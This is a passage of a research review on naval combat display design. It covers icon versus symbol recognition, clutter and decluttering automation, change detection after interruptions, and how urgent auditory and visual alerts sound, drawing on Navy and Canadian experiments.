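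In *Symbicons*, Smallman, Oonk and colleagues (2001) repeated the test with 36 students. Twelve saw symbols, twelve icons and twelve a new hybrid. Each student named 160 pictures, covering four airborne types (bomber, fighter, helicopter and missile) and four naval types (carrier, cruiser, submarine and tanker) at several headings and in four affiliations. On average, students named the symbols 394 milliseconds faster than the icons and about 12 percent more accurately. Practice improved their accuracy with the icons but did not close the gap in speed. The researchers found no significant difference when students named the heading or affiliation instead.

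Four tenths of a second hardly matters for a single track. The errors matter more, because an operator who mistakes a bomber for a fighter may not look again.

The test favored the icons by showing them much larger than a real console could. Each filled a square 1.5 inches wide, and 48 icons of that size would cover a 15-inch monitor. But the icons appeared alone, and people recognize an object drawn in perspective more easily when the scene around it has the same perspective.

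### Searching a crowded map

In the search experiments, students looked for six matching tracks among 48, with the icons shown in a landscape. The students did not have to speak, so the letters no longer had an advantage. Altitude was equally easy to find with symbols and icons, but other searches showed clear differences between the two.

| Students searched for | Plan view | Perspective view |
|---|---|---|
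| Type of ship or aircraft | Similar times, but far more errors with icons | Symbols about twice as fast; more than 20 percent errors with icons |
| Affiliation | Symbols faster | Symbols faster |
| Heading | Icons 5.3 seconds faster | Symbols 10.9 seconds faster |
| Speed | Icons faster | Icons faster |

When students searched for a type of ship or aircraft, they made about 13 times as many errors with icons as with symbols. The ratio is so high partly because they made almost no errors with symbols, but an error rate above 20 percent with icons is bad in itself. The test may also have understated the danger, because students who chose a wrong track heard a warning tone and had to keep looking, while an operator in a CIC gets no such correction.

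The result for affiliation matters most for air defense, where an operator usually needs to find the hostile or unknown tracks first. The symbols and the realistic models used the same four colors, but Smallman and colleagues suggested that a symbol is easier to find because it is a solid patch of color, while shading and small details break up a model's color. The shape of the symbol's frame also shows affiliation.

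The icons' poor result for heading in the perspective view is harder to interpret. The researchers drew the icons' heading lines in perspective but the symbols' lines in ordinary compass directions, with north at the top of the screen. Students with symbols could therefore read the heading as they would on a flat map. Some of the 10.9 seconds must come from this difference in the lines rather than from the icons themselves.

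When students searched by speed, shown by the length of the heading line, they were 4.9 seconds faster with icons than with symbols. The researchers first thought that the icons' outlines helped students tell aircraft from ships more quickly and so waste less time on ships, but a second experiment did not support this. Finding aircraft or ships took about 8 seconds with symbols on a plan view and about 10 with icons in perspective, a difference that was not significant. A simpler explanation is that the heading line was the only black line attached to an icon, while a symbol also had a black frame. If so, drawing the line in another color might give symbols the same benefit.

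The groups were small, but Winters and colleagues also found realistic aircraft in a three-dimensional display harder to search than flat symbols. In two of their tasks, putting more of the information operators needed into the symbols improved response times by 40 to 60 percent without requiring lifelike pictures.

### A scenario that kept changing

An operator also has to remember what the tracks are doing as the picture changes. *Promoting Rapid Situation Awareness in Tactical Displays* tested this with an air-defense scenario. The researchers stopped the action every 30 seconds and asked each person in the three groups to recall details of four randomly chosen tracks.

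One group saw icons in perspective, another saw icons on a plan view, and a third saw symbols on a plan view. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the view, and comparing the last two shows the effect of using icons instead of symbols. On the plan view, people knew the aircraft's headings better with icons, which point where the aircraft is going, than with symbols, which stay upright and show heading only by a line. This agrees with the search experiment and is the most consistent finding in the icons' favor.

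The slow start of the perspective group is less informative about icons, because its display differed from the flat display with symbols in both the view and the use of icons. No group saw symbols in perspective, so the scenario cannot show whether icons do extra harm in that view, as they did in the search for types of aircraft. The questions also tested only whether people had taken in details of the tracks, while a captain has to understand what those details mean and what an aircraft may do next.

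### Why small aircraft look alike

Fighters look alike because they do similar work, so realistic icons of them look alike too. In the first naming experiment, most errors involved the icons that looked most alike, such as those for cruisers and frigates, which have similar hulls and masts. Designers can make symbols as different as necessary, since a C and an F don't have to look like ships. Labels would also distinguish the icons, but they would add clutter and turn the icons into a kind of symbol.

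The shape of a realistic icon also conveys too many things at once. Its outline in perspective depends on the aircraft's type, its heading, and whether it is climbing or descending, so an aircraft flying level to the northeast can look like one climbing to the east. By contrast, a symbol's frame has a single outline for each affiliation and category, however the aircraft is moving.

The worst viewing angle is along the line of flight, where the nose hides the tail and a tilt is hard to see. An aircraft flying straight at a ship appears at this angle from any viewpoint behind the ship. A crew in the position of USS Vincennes would therefore have had trouble telling from the model alone whether the airliner was climbing. In the experiments, the arrows on the altitude posts made up for this weakness.

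Size adds to the confusion, because no tactical map can show aircraft to scale. On a map that fits 100 nautical miles into 12 inches, a 60-foot fighter would be about a thousandth of an inch long. If the designer enlarges the icon to a quarter of an inch so that operators can see it, it covers two nautical miles of the map, and two aircraft that far apart would seem to touch.

A lifelike icon also requires somebody to decide what the aircraft is, because it has to show a particular type, while a square or a clover can stand for an unidentified aircraft. When an operator on Vincennes typed "F-14" as the airliner's tag, the large screen showed the tag as text. A realistic display could have shown a small fighter flying toward the ship, based on no better evidence. A crew would probably find the picture more convincing than the text. The San Diego experiments can't show whether this is true,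 because every icon in them was correct.

### Symbicons

Smallman and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of both kinds of picture in a hybrid called a Symbicon. They made one in three steps:

1. They took the letter or mark from the middle of a standard symbol, which shows the type of ship or aircraft.
2. They put it inside a simple outline of an aircraft or a ship, and turned the outline to show the heading. The letter stayed upright.
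3. They filled the outline with the color of the affiliation and added a line for speed.

Students named the hybrid Symbicons 405 milliseconds faster than realistic icons and about as fast as standard symbols. Because a Symbicon's outline turns as a realistic icon does, this result also counters an objection to the earlier test, that symbols were easier to learn only because they never turned.

The other results disappointed the designers, who had hoped that Symbicons would beat standard symbols for heading and for telling aircraft from ships. Students separated aircraft from ships faster with Symbicons in the first block of trials, but the advantage disappeared with practice, and there was no difference for heading. The researchers thought that naming one large picture at a time was too easy to reveal a benefit. This is a fair point, since the realistic icons had shown an advantage for heading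 on a crowded map but showed none here. They planned to test Symbicons in a search task, where the turned outline should be easier to notice out of the corner of the eye.

The design has two drawbacks for air defense. The researchers removed the standard frame because they considered it redundant with color, which left only color to show affiliation. A friend and a hostile would therefore look the same on a screen with failed or washed-out color. The researchers also used the fighter's outline for every airborne track, including missiles, so only the mark inside distinguished an aircraft from a missile. Crews confused aircraft with missiles in the shootdowns of 2003 and 2024, so an air-defense version would need different outlines for them.

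### Silhouettes on a threat-warning console

Abstract symbols can also be hard to use. The SLQ-32 is a Navy console that detects the radars of ships, aircraft and missiles and warns of threats. *User Interface Design and Evaluation of a Shipboard Electronic Warfare Console* (Miller, 1993), a Virginia Tech dissertation, describes the console's existing symbols as a cryptic set of lines and dots. They appear in three rings, with friends in the inner ring, missiles in the middle ring and everything else in the outer ring. The display shows the direction of each radar but not its distance, so a friend in the inner ring may be farther away than a hostile ship in the outer one.

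Twelve students used eight versions of the console, one a day. The versions combined three choices: the rings or a map that showed distance, one color or several, and the old symbols or flat silhouettes from NATO's draft standard. The students identified radars at three levels of crowding. Miller scored their performance and separately analyzed their workload ratings.

| Change | Improvement over the existing console |
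|---|---|
| Showing distance | 60 percent |
| Using color | 17 percent |
| Using silhouettes | 15 percent |

The silhouettes helped, but the missing distance was a much bigger problem. A second experiment suggests something similar. Miller built two consoles that kept the distance, color and silhouettes but replaced the paper reference books with a searchable on-screen library. Operators processed twice as many radars on these consoles as they had on either the original console or the version with only the first three improvements.

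These results don't contradict the San Diego experiments, because the pictures were so different. A silhouette leaves out shading, perspective and most details, and a designer can exaggerate the features that distinguish one type from another. Miller describes a 1991 study in which search times and errors fell after Blackwell and Cuomo simplified the shapes of a missile-warning system's symbols and strengthened their critical features.

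An earlier NATO test, which Miller also describes, measured preference as well as performance. Its participants had experience with NTDS or electronic-warfare consoles but only brief training with the new silhouettes. They preferred color-filled silhouettes to standard NTDS symbols and also performed better with them, selecting targets faster and making fewer errors. Color probably accounted for part of the gain, since NTDS symbols with color and text tags also outperformed the standard ones.

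Miller argued that an operator who sees a missile silhouette needs "no further mental processing" to identify it as a missile. This helps when the classification is right, but the console's computer was often wrong, and operators always had to check its answer. They could become less likely to check if they understood the picture without thinking. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had already trusted an incorrect missile symbol.

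### Beginners, and displays that people will use

Realistic pictures seem to help beginners most. In a 1986 experiment, Florence and Geiselman found a small advantage for icons on flat displays, but their participants had only one minute to learn the pictures. Smallman and colleagues thought this was too short to learn the symbols properly. Their own students studied for five minutes, had to pass a test, and then did better with symbols at most tasks. Similarly, a study of office software, *The Effects Of Realistic Versus Unrealistic Desktop Interface Designs* (1995), found that a realistic desktop made beginners faster at editing tasks, while experts worked about equally fast with both designs.

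Console operators train for much longer than five minutes, so an advantage that lasts only while people learn the symbols helps them little. It could be more useful to a visiting officer who has a minute to understand the shared screen.

A better argument for realism is that officers have to be willing to use a display. The TADMUS designers had to drop a module from their prototype that crews disliked. If a lifelike picture persuaded a captain to look at altitudes himself, that could outweigh searching a few seconds more slowly. The Navy could test this by letting officers work with both kinds of display and showing them their own times and errors before asking which they want.

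## What happens when the screen fills with tracks?

A crowded screen causes three problems, which people usually group together as "clutter". Symbols overlap, which makes them hard to read and select. Finding a particular track takes longer. Operators also miss changes, such as an aircraft turning toward the ship. A remedy for one problem may not help with another. For example, zooming in separates overlapping symbols, but it doesn't help an officer who was looking elsewhere when an aircraft turned.

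A single clutter score can hide these differences. Lohrenz (2009) tested a formula that predicts how cluttered an electronic map will look from the density of its colors and how much its features stand out. Its scores correlated with people's clutter ratings at 0.76 in one experiment and 0.86 in another. Designers could use such a formula to check whether a map background is too busy. But the formula predicts how cluttered a map looks, not how quickly an operator can search it. An operator may still find a hostile aircraft quickly on a busy-looking screen if its symbol is the only red one.

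### Overlapping symbols

Symbols overlap more often as a screen fills, even when they are placed at random. In their 2002 experiment, Winters and colleagues used symbols about 30 pixels square on a screen of 1,280 by 1,024 pixels. If 50 such symbols were placed at random on that screen, about 13 percent would overlap another. The share would be 24 percent with 100 symbols and 56 percent with 300.

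Real tracks overlap more, because aircraft fly in groups and follow the same routes. If the same screen showed 500 nautical miles from top to bottom, each symbol would cover about 15 miles, and the symbols for a group of drones a few miles across would pile on top of one another. Even partial overlap led people to miss friends and hostiles in the Australian detection test.

Overlap also makes a track harder to hook. Winters and colleagues noticed that people grew frustrated trying to select overlapping tracks when the details appeared in a fixed corner of the screen. Putting the details beside the track did not make people consistently faster, and the text box hid any symbols underneath. The box had only seven lines, about half as many as the Aegis read-outs of the time.

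Zooming in to half the range would reduce the overlap in the 300-symbol example from 56 percent to about 19 percent. But three quarters of the area would then be off the screen.

### The cost of each added track

Researchers usually describe search time as a straight line:

*T = a + bN*

Here *N* is the number of symbols on the screen. The base time *a* covers whatever does not depend on *N*, such as pressing the button. The slope *b* is the time each symbol adds.

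In the Australian test, each added symbol lengthened a search for an unknown by 12 milliseconds and a search for a hostile by 25. At those rates, going from 10 symbols to 50 would add about half a second to a search for an unknown and one second to a search for a hostile. Going from 10 to 300 would add about 3.5 and 7 seconds, if the rates stayed constant. The test used no more than 40 symbols, so it can't show whether they would beyond that number.

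Color or brightness can keep search time from rising by more than a little as symbols are added. People notice one red symbol among blue ones about as quickly on a full screen as on an empty one, because they don't have to examine the blue symbols. This works only if the difference is large and no other symbol has the same color or brightness. If hostile ships are also red, an operator looking for a hostile aircraft has to check shape as well as color, so each added red symbol lengthens the search. Color still helps, because if 20 of 300 symbols are red, the operator has to look through only those 20.

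Color also lets people see similar symbols as a group. McFadden and colleagues chose a counting task partly because earlier work had shown that grouping greatly speeds up the search for several targets. An air-defense officer needs to know where all the hostile tracks are, so counting is closer to the real job. But every screen in the experiment had 50 symbols, so it didn't measure how performance changes with the number of symbols.

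### Three hundred tracks in the Persian Gulf

Winters and colleagues tested whether the advantages of flat symbols or three-dimensional icons would persist on a crowded display. They showed 45 people, most of them on active duty in the Navy, a still picture of the Gulf with 296 tracks and marked points. Each person used one of five displays. Four were plan views that used either color NTDS or MIL-STD-2525B symbols and showed a track's details either beside it or in a fixed corner. The fifth was a perspective view with realistic icons.

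The experimenter filtered the picture before each task, so irrelevant tracks shrank to colored dots, or to small cubes in the perspective view. A track's details appeared when the participant moved the cursor over it. The table gives average times in seconds for the three displays when these details appeared in a fixed corner. Its second column shows how many tracks a person using NTDS symbols had to check.

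| Task | Tracks to check | Color NTDS | MIL-STD-2525B | Icons in perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find airliners over water below 25,000 feet | 30 | 113 | 92 | 80 |
| Find tankers among neutral ships | 44 | 87 | 33 | 93 |
| Find friendly aircraft with no Mode 4 reply | 12 | 41 | 42 | 54 |
| Count suspect fighters | 12 | 27 | 13 | 25 |

The NTDS times average two to four seconds per track, roughly 100 times as long as a symbol takes when the operator only has to look at it. This estimate is crude because the times include reading out track numbers, but it suggests that opening tracks one by one takes far longer than scanning a crowded screen.

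The MIL-STD-2525B symbols saved time when they showed the information people needed. Tanker symbols carried the letters OT, so people could spot the six tankers and open only those tracks. No symbol showed whether an aircraft had answered in Mode 4, so people had to open every friendly track, and the newer symbols gave no advantage. A missing reply was part of the evidence in the shootdowns of 2003 and 2024, so it might be more important to show on the symbol than the type of ship.

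The large number of tracks may also have cancelled an advantage of the perspective view. Although its icons had drop lines and the researchers stretched the vertical scale tenfold, people did not find low airliners significantly faster than with flat symbols. With 94 aircraft on the screen, they may have had trouble matching lines to aircraft, or they may have ignored the lines and read the numbers. The researchers suggested highlighting the selected track's line, which would address the first problem.

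With only nine people per display, the experiment could have missed a real benefit for altitude. It also used only one load for each task, so it can't show how many tracks make drop lines useless. The perspective display was probably at a disadvantage because participants could not zoom or turn the view and because it showed more tracks than the plan views did.

### Dimming the less threatening aircraft

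Software can reduce the number of tracks that draw an operator's attention. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) tested software that rated the threat from every aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. In a simulated air-defense task, 27 experienced Navy users monitored a crowded airspace and took defensive action against serious threats.

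Dimming improved the timeliness of responses to threatening aircraft by 25 percent over an ordinary display. The benefit was largest for threats away from the center of the screen, and 25 of the 27 users preferred the dimmed display. The practical value depends on how long responses normally take. Cutting a one-minute response by a quarter would save 15 seconds, in which an aircraft at 480 knots flies two miles, while the same cut to a ten-second response would save 2.5 seconds, or a third of a mile.

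The rule for choosing which symbols to dim works roughly like this:

1. The software rates the threat from each aircraft, based on its current data.
2. It compares the rating with a cutoff.
3. It dims the symbol if the rating is below the cutoff.
4. It repeats the rating as the aircraft moves, and brightens the symbol if the rating rises far enough.

*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) described the rating rules as relatively simple. These may or may not be the rules that Liebhaber and Feher based on cues such as origin, IFF mode and altitude. Experienced people differed in their ratings, and Liebhaber and Feher's rules gave ratings within the range of theirs. Even a rule that rated aircraft as well as an expert would therefore dim some that another expert would keep bright.

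The choice of cutoff matters as much as the rating. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes an experiment that compared medium and high cutoffs. As an invented example, suppose 50 aircraft include five real threats, and each aircraft takes two seconds to check. A medium cutoff leaves 20 symbols bright, including all five threats, and the operator can check them in 40 seconds. A high cutoff leaves eight bright, which takes 16 seconds, but one threat is among the 42 dim symbols. Finding it could take another 84 seconds, for a total of 100, which is as long as checking every aircraft on an ordinary display.

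The Navy users seem to have guarded against this kind of error. They distrusted the software's ratings and spot-checked them, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged threatening. An earlier conference version by St. John, Manes and colleagues (2004) was slightly less cautious, reporting no effect at all. Users apparently relied on the dimming to decide where to look first, then assessed the aircraft themselves.

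It is harder to tell why they were faster. The software dimmed the aircraft it rated less threatening, and users were looking for threats, so a bright symbol also hinted at the answer. Dimming the same number of aircraft by some other rule, such as distance, would show how much of the gain came from having fewer bright symbols. The experiment also can't show whether crews would keep spot-checking after months of using software that was nearly always right.

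### Dimming, removal and filters

Removing a track leaves a cleaner screen than dimming it, but makes a mistake much harder to find.

| Method | What decides which tracks fade | If the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator filter that hides tracks | A category that the operator picked | The track stays invisible until someone changes the filter |
| Operator filter that leaves dots | A category that the operator picked | The position stays visible, but not the full symbol |
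| Automatic dimming | The software's threat rating | The operator can still see the track but may notice it late |
| Automatic removal | The software's threat rating | The operator has no sign that the track exists |

St. John and colleagues compared dimming with an ordinary display but not with removal, so the advantage of dimming over removal is inferred rather than measured.

A filter that an operator sets is easier to understand than an automatic one. Someone who has just hidden all neutral ships knows what is missing, but he may later forget the setting or hand over his console to a colleague who doesn't know about it. The filter also relies on the identity already assigned to each track, so hiding "friends" also hides an attacker mislabeled as a friend. An automatic rule can respond when an airliner suddenly turns toward the ship, but the operator can't easily predict which symbols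 it will dim. If an aircraft's rating hovers around the cutoff, its symbol could also keep changing brightness and distract the operator. Designers can prevent this by requiring the rating to rise clearly above the cutoff before the symbol brightens, and to fall clearly below it before the symbol dims.

No form of decluttering would have corrected the main errors on USS Vincennes or USS Gettysburg. In both cases, the aircraft were flying toward the ships, and the crews had not recognized them as airliners or friends, so a rule that dims less threatening tracks would probably have left them bright. Decluttering helps against the opposite error, in which a crew overlooks a real attacker.

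### Missed changes and instant replay

People notice a change on a screen largely because they see it happen. If they look away or the screen goes blank, they have to compare the new picture with what they remember of the old one, and they remember little of it. They also have to work out which symbol is which.

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes tested five ways of helping people catch up after an interruption. Thirty-five members of the public monitored about 50 aircraft on a map of 170 by 120 nautical miles and reported important changes. About half of these changes were aircraft crossing a range ring toward the ship, and a quarter were new arrivals. The others included sudden descents, turns toward the ship and departures from an airway. Each person went through three 15-minute scenarios, and in each one the screen went blank three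 times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes.

The fastest aircraft could fly about 16 nautical miles in two minutes. If 50 aircraft were spread at random over that map, each would be, on average, only about 10 miles from its nearest neighbor. After a long interruption, the symbol closest to an aircraft's old position could easily belong to a different aircraft.

Each person used one of the five displays. The table gives average times for the changes that people reported correctly, excluding the time when the screen was blank.

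| Display | What it added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary map | Nothing | 17 seconds to report a change while watching, 23 after an interruption |
| Basic replay | A replay of events since the start of the last interruption, at 20 times normal speed | 22 seconds while watching, 32 after an interruption |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles on changed aircraft, but only during the replay | Fewer misses than with the ordinary map or basic replay |
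| Markers on the live map | Red triangles that stayed until the person reported the change | Few misses, but the most wrong answers about what had changed |
| Change table | A list of each change, its time and the aircraft, linked to the map | 1 second while watching, 10 after an interruption, and no misses |

According to St. John and Smallman's 2006 paper, people without help missed 30 percent of the changes that happened while they were watching and up to 48 percent of those that happened during interruptions. Basic replay made matters worse. Replaying a two-minute gap took six seconds, and people had to spot the change at high speed while missing live events. They still used replay more than 30 times per scenario and did not use it less as they gained experience. The researchers saw this as naive realism, since a replay looks like the events themselves.

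The test's design partly explains the change table's results. The software detected every change that counted, described it correctly and listed it beside the map, so people could almost copy the answers. A real system would list trivial changes and miss some important ones. Comparing the table with the markers on the live map is more informative because both relied on the same perfect detection. Only the table described what had changed, and people who had only the markers often guessed. Just seven people used each display, and none were Navy operators, so the exact times are less reliable than the large differences between displays.

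Marking changes on the map also adds to the clutter. In an earlier experiment that St. John and Smallman describe, people took 29 percent longer to find critical changes when the software circled the aircraft than when it listed the changes in a table. But an operator has to look away from the map to read the table.

A record of changes might have helped on Vincennes, where people reported a descent that had not happened. The table would have had no entry for a loss of altitude, although a missing entry is harder to notice than one that is there.

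### How many tracks does a raid produce?

Recent attacks suggest how many hostile tracks a crew may face. In October 2023, the destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles over the Red Sea in about nine hours. On January 9, 2024, American and British forces there shot down 18 drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and a ballistic missile, according to U.S. Central Command. Israel's military counted more than 300 drones and missiles in Iran's attack of April 2024. Ukraine's air force counted more than 800 drones, including decoys, in one Russian attack in September 2025.

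The average number of tracks on a screen at one time differs from these totals, because it equals the rate at which tracks appear multiplied by the time each one stays. Suppose 800 drones arrive over ten hours, or 80 an hour. A national command center that follows each drone for five hours would have about 400 on its map at a time. A battery that sees a tenth of them, for 45 minutes each, would have about six. Airliners, friendly aircraft and ships would add to both figures, and near a busy coast they could easily outnumber the attackers.

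Friendly fire can happen even when there are few hostile tracks. Gettysburg fired on friendly jets during fighting in which its strike group shot down only four missiles and drones. The crew's problem, like that of the Patriot unit tested in 2006, was a faulty picture rather than too many symbols to search. The three F-15Es shot down over Kuwait in 2026 were reportedly also sharing the airspace with Iranian drones.

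The laboratory loads of 50 and 296 tracks are therefore not obviously too small for a single ship or battery. The displays were unrealistic mainly because each symbol stood for one real object, whereas a crew in a raid may see duplicates, decoys and tracks that vanish and return under new numbers. The heaviest load was also a still picture, and the moving scenarios in the replay experiment lasted 15 minutes, while a real raid can go on for hours. Participants in that experiment worked alone, with no voice circuits to follow and no colleagues who might give them a wrong altitude.

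More realistic tests are difficult to run. *Addressing Challenges of Human AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems*, a set of slides from 2025, says that people solve unrealistic scenarios too easily, but that realistic areas of operation raise secrecy problems and realistic planning would make an experiment last for weeks. Some realistic difficulties would still be simple to add. Researchers could repeat the dimming experiment with a few duplicate tracks and a few friendly aircraft whose IFF replies never reach the screen, and count how often crews fire on them.

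## How should a console signal that something is urgent?

An alert draws an operator's attention to something he isn't already watching. To be useful, it must also indicate how soon he has to respond. *On using psychophysical techniques to achieve urgency mapping in auditory warnings* (Hellier and Edworthy, 1999) describes the goal as urgency mapping, or matching how urgent a warning sounds to how urgent the situation is. Researchers know a good deal about how to make a sound seem urgent, but much less about what air-defense crews do after they hear it.

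The alerts on Canada's Halifax-class frigates had no such mapping. *Evaluation of Audio and Visual Alerts During a Divided Attention Task* (Nakashima and Crébolder, 2010) reports that the ships' system sent every alert to every operator, relevant or not. The same tone accompanied system errors and torpedo warnings, and it sounded so often that operators switched it off. The alerts also appeared as flashing text at the bottom of one screen, but operators could dismiss the text without reading it.

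### How fast must a warning pulse?

Most auditory warnings consist of short pulses of sound with gaps between them. People judge a warning as more urgent when the pulses come faster, and the relationship roughly follows a power law:

*U = kOᵐ*

Here *U* is the urgency that listeners report, and *O* is a measurable property of the sound, such as pulses per second. The constant *k* depends on the rating scale. The exponent *m* shows how strongly the property affects urgency. If *m* is 1, doubling the pulse rate doubles the reported urgency.

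Hellier and Edworthy (1989), in *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, asked 12 students to rank short bursts of sound and rate their urgency from 0 to 100. The table gives their exponents alongside later ones. Russo and Jones (2007), in *Urgency is a non-monotonic function of pulse rate*, quote the two exponents from 1999 and add their own measurement.

| Property of the sound | Exponent | Increase needed to sound twice as urgent |
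|---|---|---|
| Speed (Hellier and Edworthy, 1989) | 0.61 | 3.1 times |
| Speed (Russo and Jones, 2007) | 1.10 | 1.9 times |
| Speed (Hellier and Edworthy, 1999) | 1.35 | 1.7 times |
| Number of repetitions (1989) | 0.69 | 2.7 times |
| Length (1989) | 0.49 | 4.1 times |
| Pitch (1999) | 0.37 | 6.5 times |

The last column comes from the formula. Doubling *U* means multiplying *O* by 2^(1/*m*). With the 1999 exponent for speed, that is 2^(1/1.35), or about 1.67. A warning with two pulses per second would therefore need about 3.3 per second, so the time between pulse starts would fall from 500 milliseconds to 300.

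With the 1989 exponent, the same warning would need 6.2 pulses per second, or one every 160 milliseconds. Hellier and Edworthy used pulses 200 milliseconds long, which would overlap at that rate. If that lower exponent is right, a designer who chose 3.3 pulses per second would make the warning only about 37 percent more urgent.

The 1989 ratings were capped at 100, which may have held down the scores of the fastest sounds and lowered the exponent. Gonzalez, Lewis and Baldwin (2012), who studied warnings for drivers in *Revisiting pulse rate, frequency and perceived urgency*, suggested that the effect of pulse rate had weakened since the early 1990s, though they still found it more dependable than pitch. Designers can rely on the direction of the effect, but should measure its size with their own sounds and listeners.

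Faster pulses sound more urgent only up to a certain rate. In Russo and Jones's experiment, 30 people rated the urgency of pulsed noise, and their ratings peaked at about 18 pulses per second. At faster rates, the pulses began to blend together and the ratings fell, then rose again once listeners heard a clear pitch.

The law works better for ranking alerts by urgency than for setting exact ratios between them. Hellier, Edworthy and Dennis (1993), in *Improving auditory warning design*, used measured exponents to calculate equal steps of urgency in three sound properties, then combined the steps in new sounds. Listeners ranked the sounds in nearly the predicted order, but some properties affected perceived urgency more than others despite the supposedly equal steps.

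Louder warnings seem more urgent too, but a designer can vary loudness only within a narrow range. A common guideline puts warnings 15 to 25 decibels above the quietest level at which a listener could hear them over the background noise. Louder warnings are only slightly easier to detect and can drown out speech that a CIC crew needs to hear. Haas and Edworthy (1995), in *Modeling the perceived urgency of multitone signals*, tested levels of 5, 25 and 40 decibels above the noise of a quiet test chamber, a much wider range than a crew could tolerate at work.

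### Military alarms with the wrong urgency

For *Perceived Urgency of Non-Verbal Auditory Alarms in the CH146 Griffon Helicopter* (2001), Arrabito, Mondor and Kent played the Canadian helicopter's five alarm tones to 25 of its pilots and 50 people who were not pilots. Listeners rated the urgency of each tone ten times, judging only by its sound. They rated the emergency locator signal most urgent, followed by the warning of low rotor speed and then the tone for an incoming radio call. The alarm for descending below a preset altitude tied for last with the signal for an encrypted radio message, so the warning that a pilot was flying too low sounded less urgent than an incoming radio call.

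Arrabito and colleagues also asked the pilots to rank the situations that trigger the alarms by seriousness. For each alarm, they found no significant correlation between how serious a pilot considered the cause and how urgent he found the sound. This is weaker evidence of bad mapping than the order of the tones, because each correlation compares different pilots' responses to the same alarm rather than comparing the alarms with one another.

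Missile warnings can be too mild as well. In *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Missile Warning System Audio Warning*, Tran (2016) played simulated versions of real aircraft warnings to 23 volunteers, seven of them former military pilots. The tone for a missile launch detected by a radar-warning receiver averaged 42 out of 100 for urgency. Two versions of another missile alarm scored 59 and 40. Adding a strong warble to the version that scored 59 raised its score to 80. Doubling its pitch instead raised the score to only 65, a gain of 9 percent rather than the 29 percent predicted by the 1999 exponent.

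The seven former pilots in Tran's study rated the missile-launch tone and one of the missile alarms much higher than the other listeners did, perhaps because some had learned what such sounds meant. With so few pilots, this evidence is weak. The larger Griffon study found no significant difference between pilots and others, but its participants were told to judge by sound alone. Training can probably make up for some badly chosen sounds, but Tran cites earlier research in which people could usually learn only five or six warnings before new ones became very hard to remember. A console with dozens of kinds of alert would do better with three or four sounds for levels of urgency, and text for the details.

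A sound that seems more urgent isn't always easier to notice. *The perceived urgency and detection time of multi-tone and frequency-modulated warning signals* (1993), a Virginia Tech thesis, describes a test in which people listened for signals in steady machinery noise while working on another task. The signals varied in loudness (65 or 79 decibels), in the gap between pulses (0, 150 or 300 milliseconds) and in how their tones were combined. Louder signals seemed more urgent, and people detected them sooner. Shorter gaps also made signals seem more urgent, but people didn't detect them any sooner.

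Russo and Jones did find that listeners responded more quickly to faster pulses, taking 385 milliseconds at about 17 pulses per second and 524 at three. But their nine listeners wore headphones in a quiet chamber. A CIC is closer to the noisy conditions in the thesis, so designers should first make an alert loud enough to hear and then use its pulse rate to show urgency.

Nakashima and Crébolder tested alerts against noise recorded in the operations room of a Halifax-class frigate. Sixteen people used three screens to classify ships as hostile or neutral, and pressed the space bar whenever there was an alert. The alert was a tone, a red bar at the bottom of all three screens, or both.

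| Alert | Average response in quiet | Average response in frigate noise |
|---|---|---|
| Tone only | 633 milliseconds | 689 milliseconds |
| Tone and red bar | 575 milliseconds | 611 milliseconds |

In noise, people took 589 milliseconds with the bar alone, which was not significantly different from their time with the combination. A tenth of a second is of little use to a crew. The better reason to include a tone is that operators can hear it while looking away from their screens, but the participants watched their screens throughout, so the experiment couldn't measure that benefit.

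The test also left out the frigates' main problem, which was that operators had learned that most alerts didn't concern them. In the test, participants missed only one alert out of more than 4,000, because every alert mattered and called for the same simple response.

### Speech and direction

A spoken warning can state what has happened, and listeners need little training to understand it. But noise masks speech more easily than it masks tones, and CIC crews already listen to several voices at once. On USS Vincennes, a spoken warning would have added another voice to crowded circuits. In the Government of Canada's *Defence researches audio warning in the cockpit*, Robert Arrabito describes a study in which the speaker's sex made no difference in quiet conditions, but listeners responded better to a male voice when other people were talking. He cautioned against basing a general rule on one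 study.

The Navy's Multi-Modal Watchstation could also make a sound in the operator's headphones seem to come from a particular direction. A designer could make an alert seem to come from the screen that shows the track, or from the aircraft's direction relative to the ship. An aircraft to the north might appear on a screen to the operator's right, so the two directions could conflict, and a crew would need one consistent rule. In one helicopter test, medical crews reacted somewhat faster to directional alarms, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

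### Flashing, brightness, color and position

Flashing can make a symbol stand out on a crowded map. Van Orden and DiVita (1993), in *Highlighting with Flicker*, summarize earlier experiments in which people found color-coded symbols faster when the symbols flickered. The flicker didn't distract people who were looking for other symbols, although distraction is the usual concern. Brightness could also help, but only when the highlighted symbols were much brighter than the rest. Dimming unimportant tracks creates a similar contrast.

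Van Orden and DiVita then examined harder searches, in which people had to combine flicker with another feature to find the target among 8, 16 or 32 items. Operators face this problem when several tracks flash and only some are aircraft.

Flashing becomes less useful as more tracks flash. Suppose a screen shows 40 tracks, an operator needs two seconds to check one, and the track he needs is among those flashing. If only that track flashes, he finds it in two seconds. If ten flash, he checks five or six on average, which takes 11 seconds. If all 40 flash, he needs an average of 41 seconds, the same as if none did. Flashing also divides the screen into only two groups, so it can't show which of ten urgent tracks is the most urgent. A console could flash only the highest-ranked track and mark the other urgent ones with a steadier signal.

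A message that stands by itself may not need to flash. Nakashima and Crébolder describe earlier tests on the same three-screen setup, in which people detected a steady red bar faster than a flashing one. The bar didn't have to stand out from dozens of similar symbols, so its sudden appearance was probably enough to draw attention. Flashing may also have slowed detection because a flashing bar is invisible part of the time.

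People also noticed the bar sooner when it appeared on all three screens than when it appeared on one. An operator reading one screen can easily miss an alert confined to another, like the frigates' flashing text. A bar worked better than a red border around the screens, whether the bar was at the upper left or centered along the top or bottom edge.

Red is a less obvious choice for alerts on an air-defense map because it already marks hostile tracks. If an alert about a broken receiver appeared in red next to an unknown aircraft, an operator might think the two were related. A color that doesn't represent an affiliation would avoid this.

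### Ordering, grouping and clearing alerts

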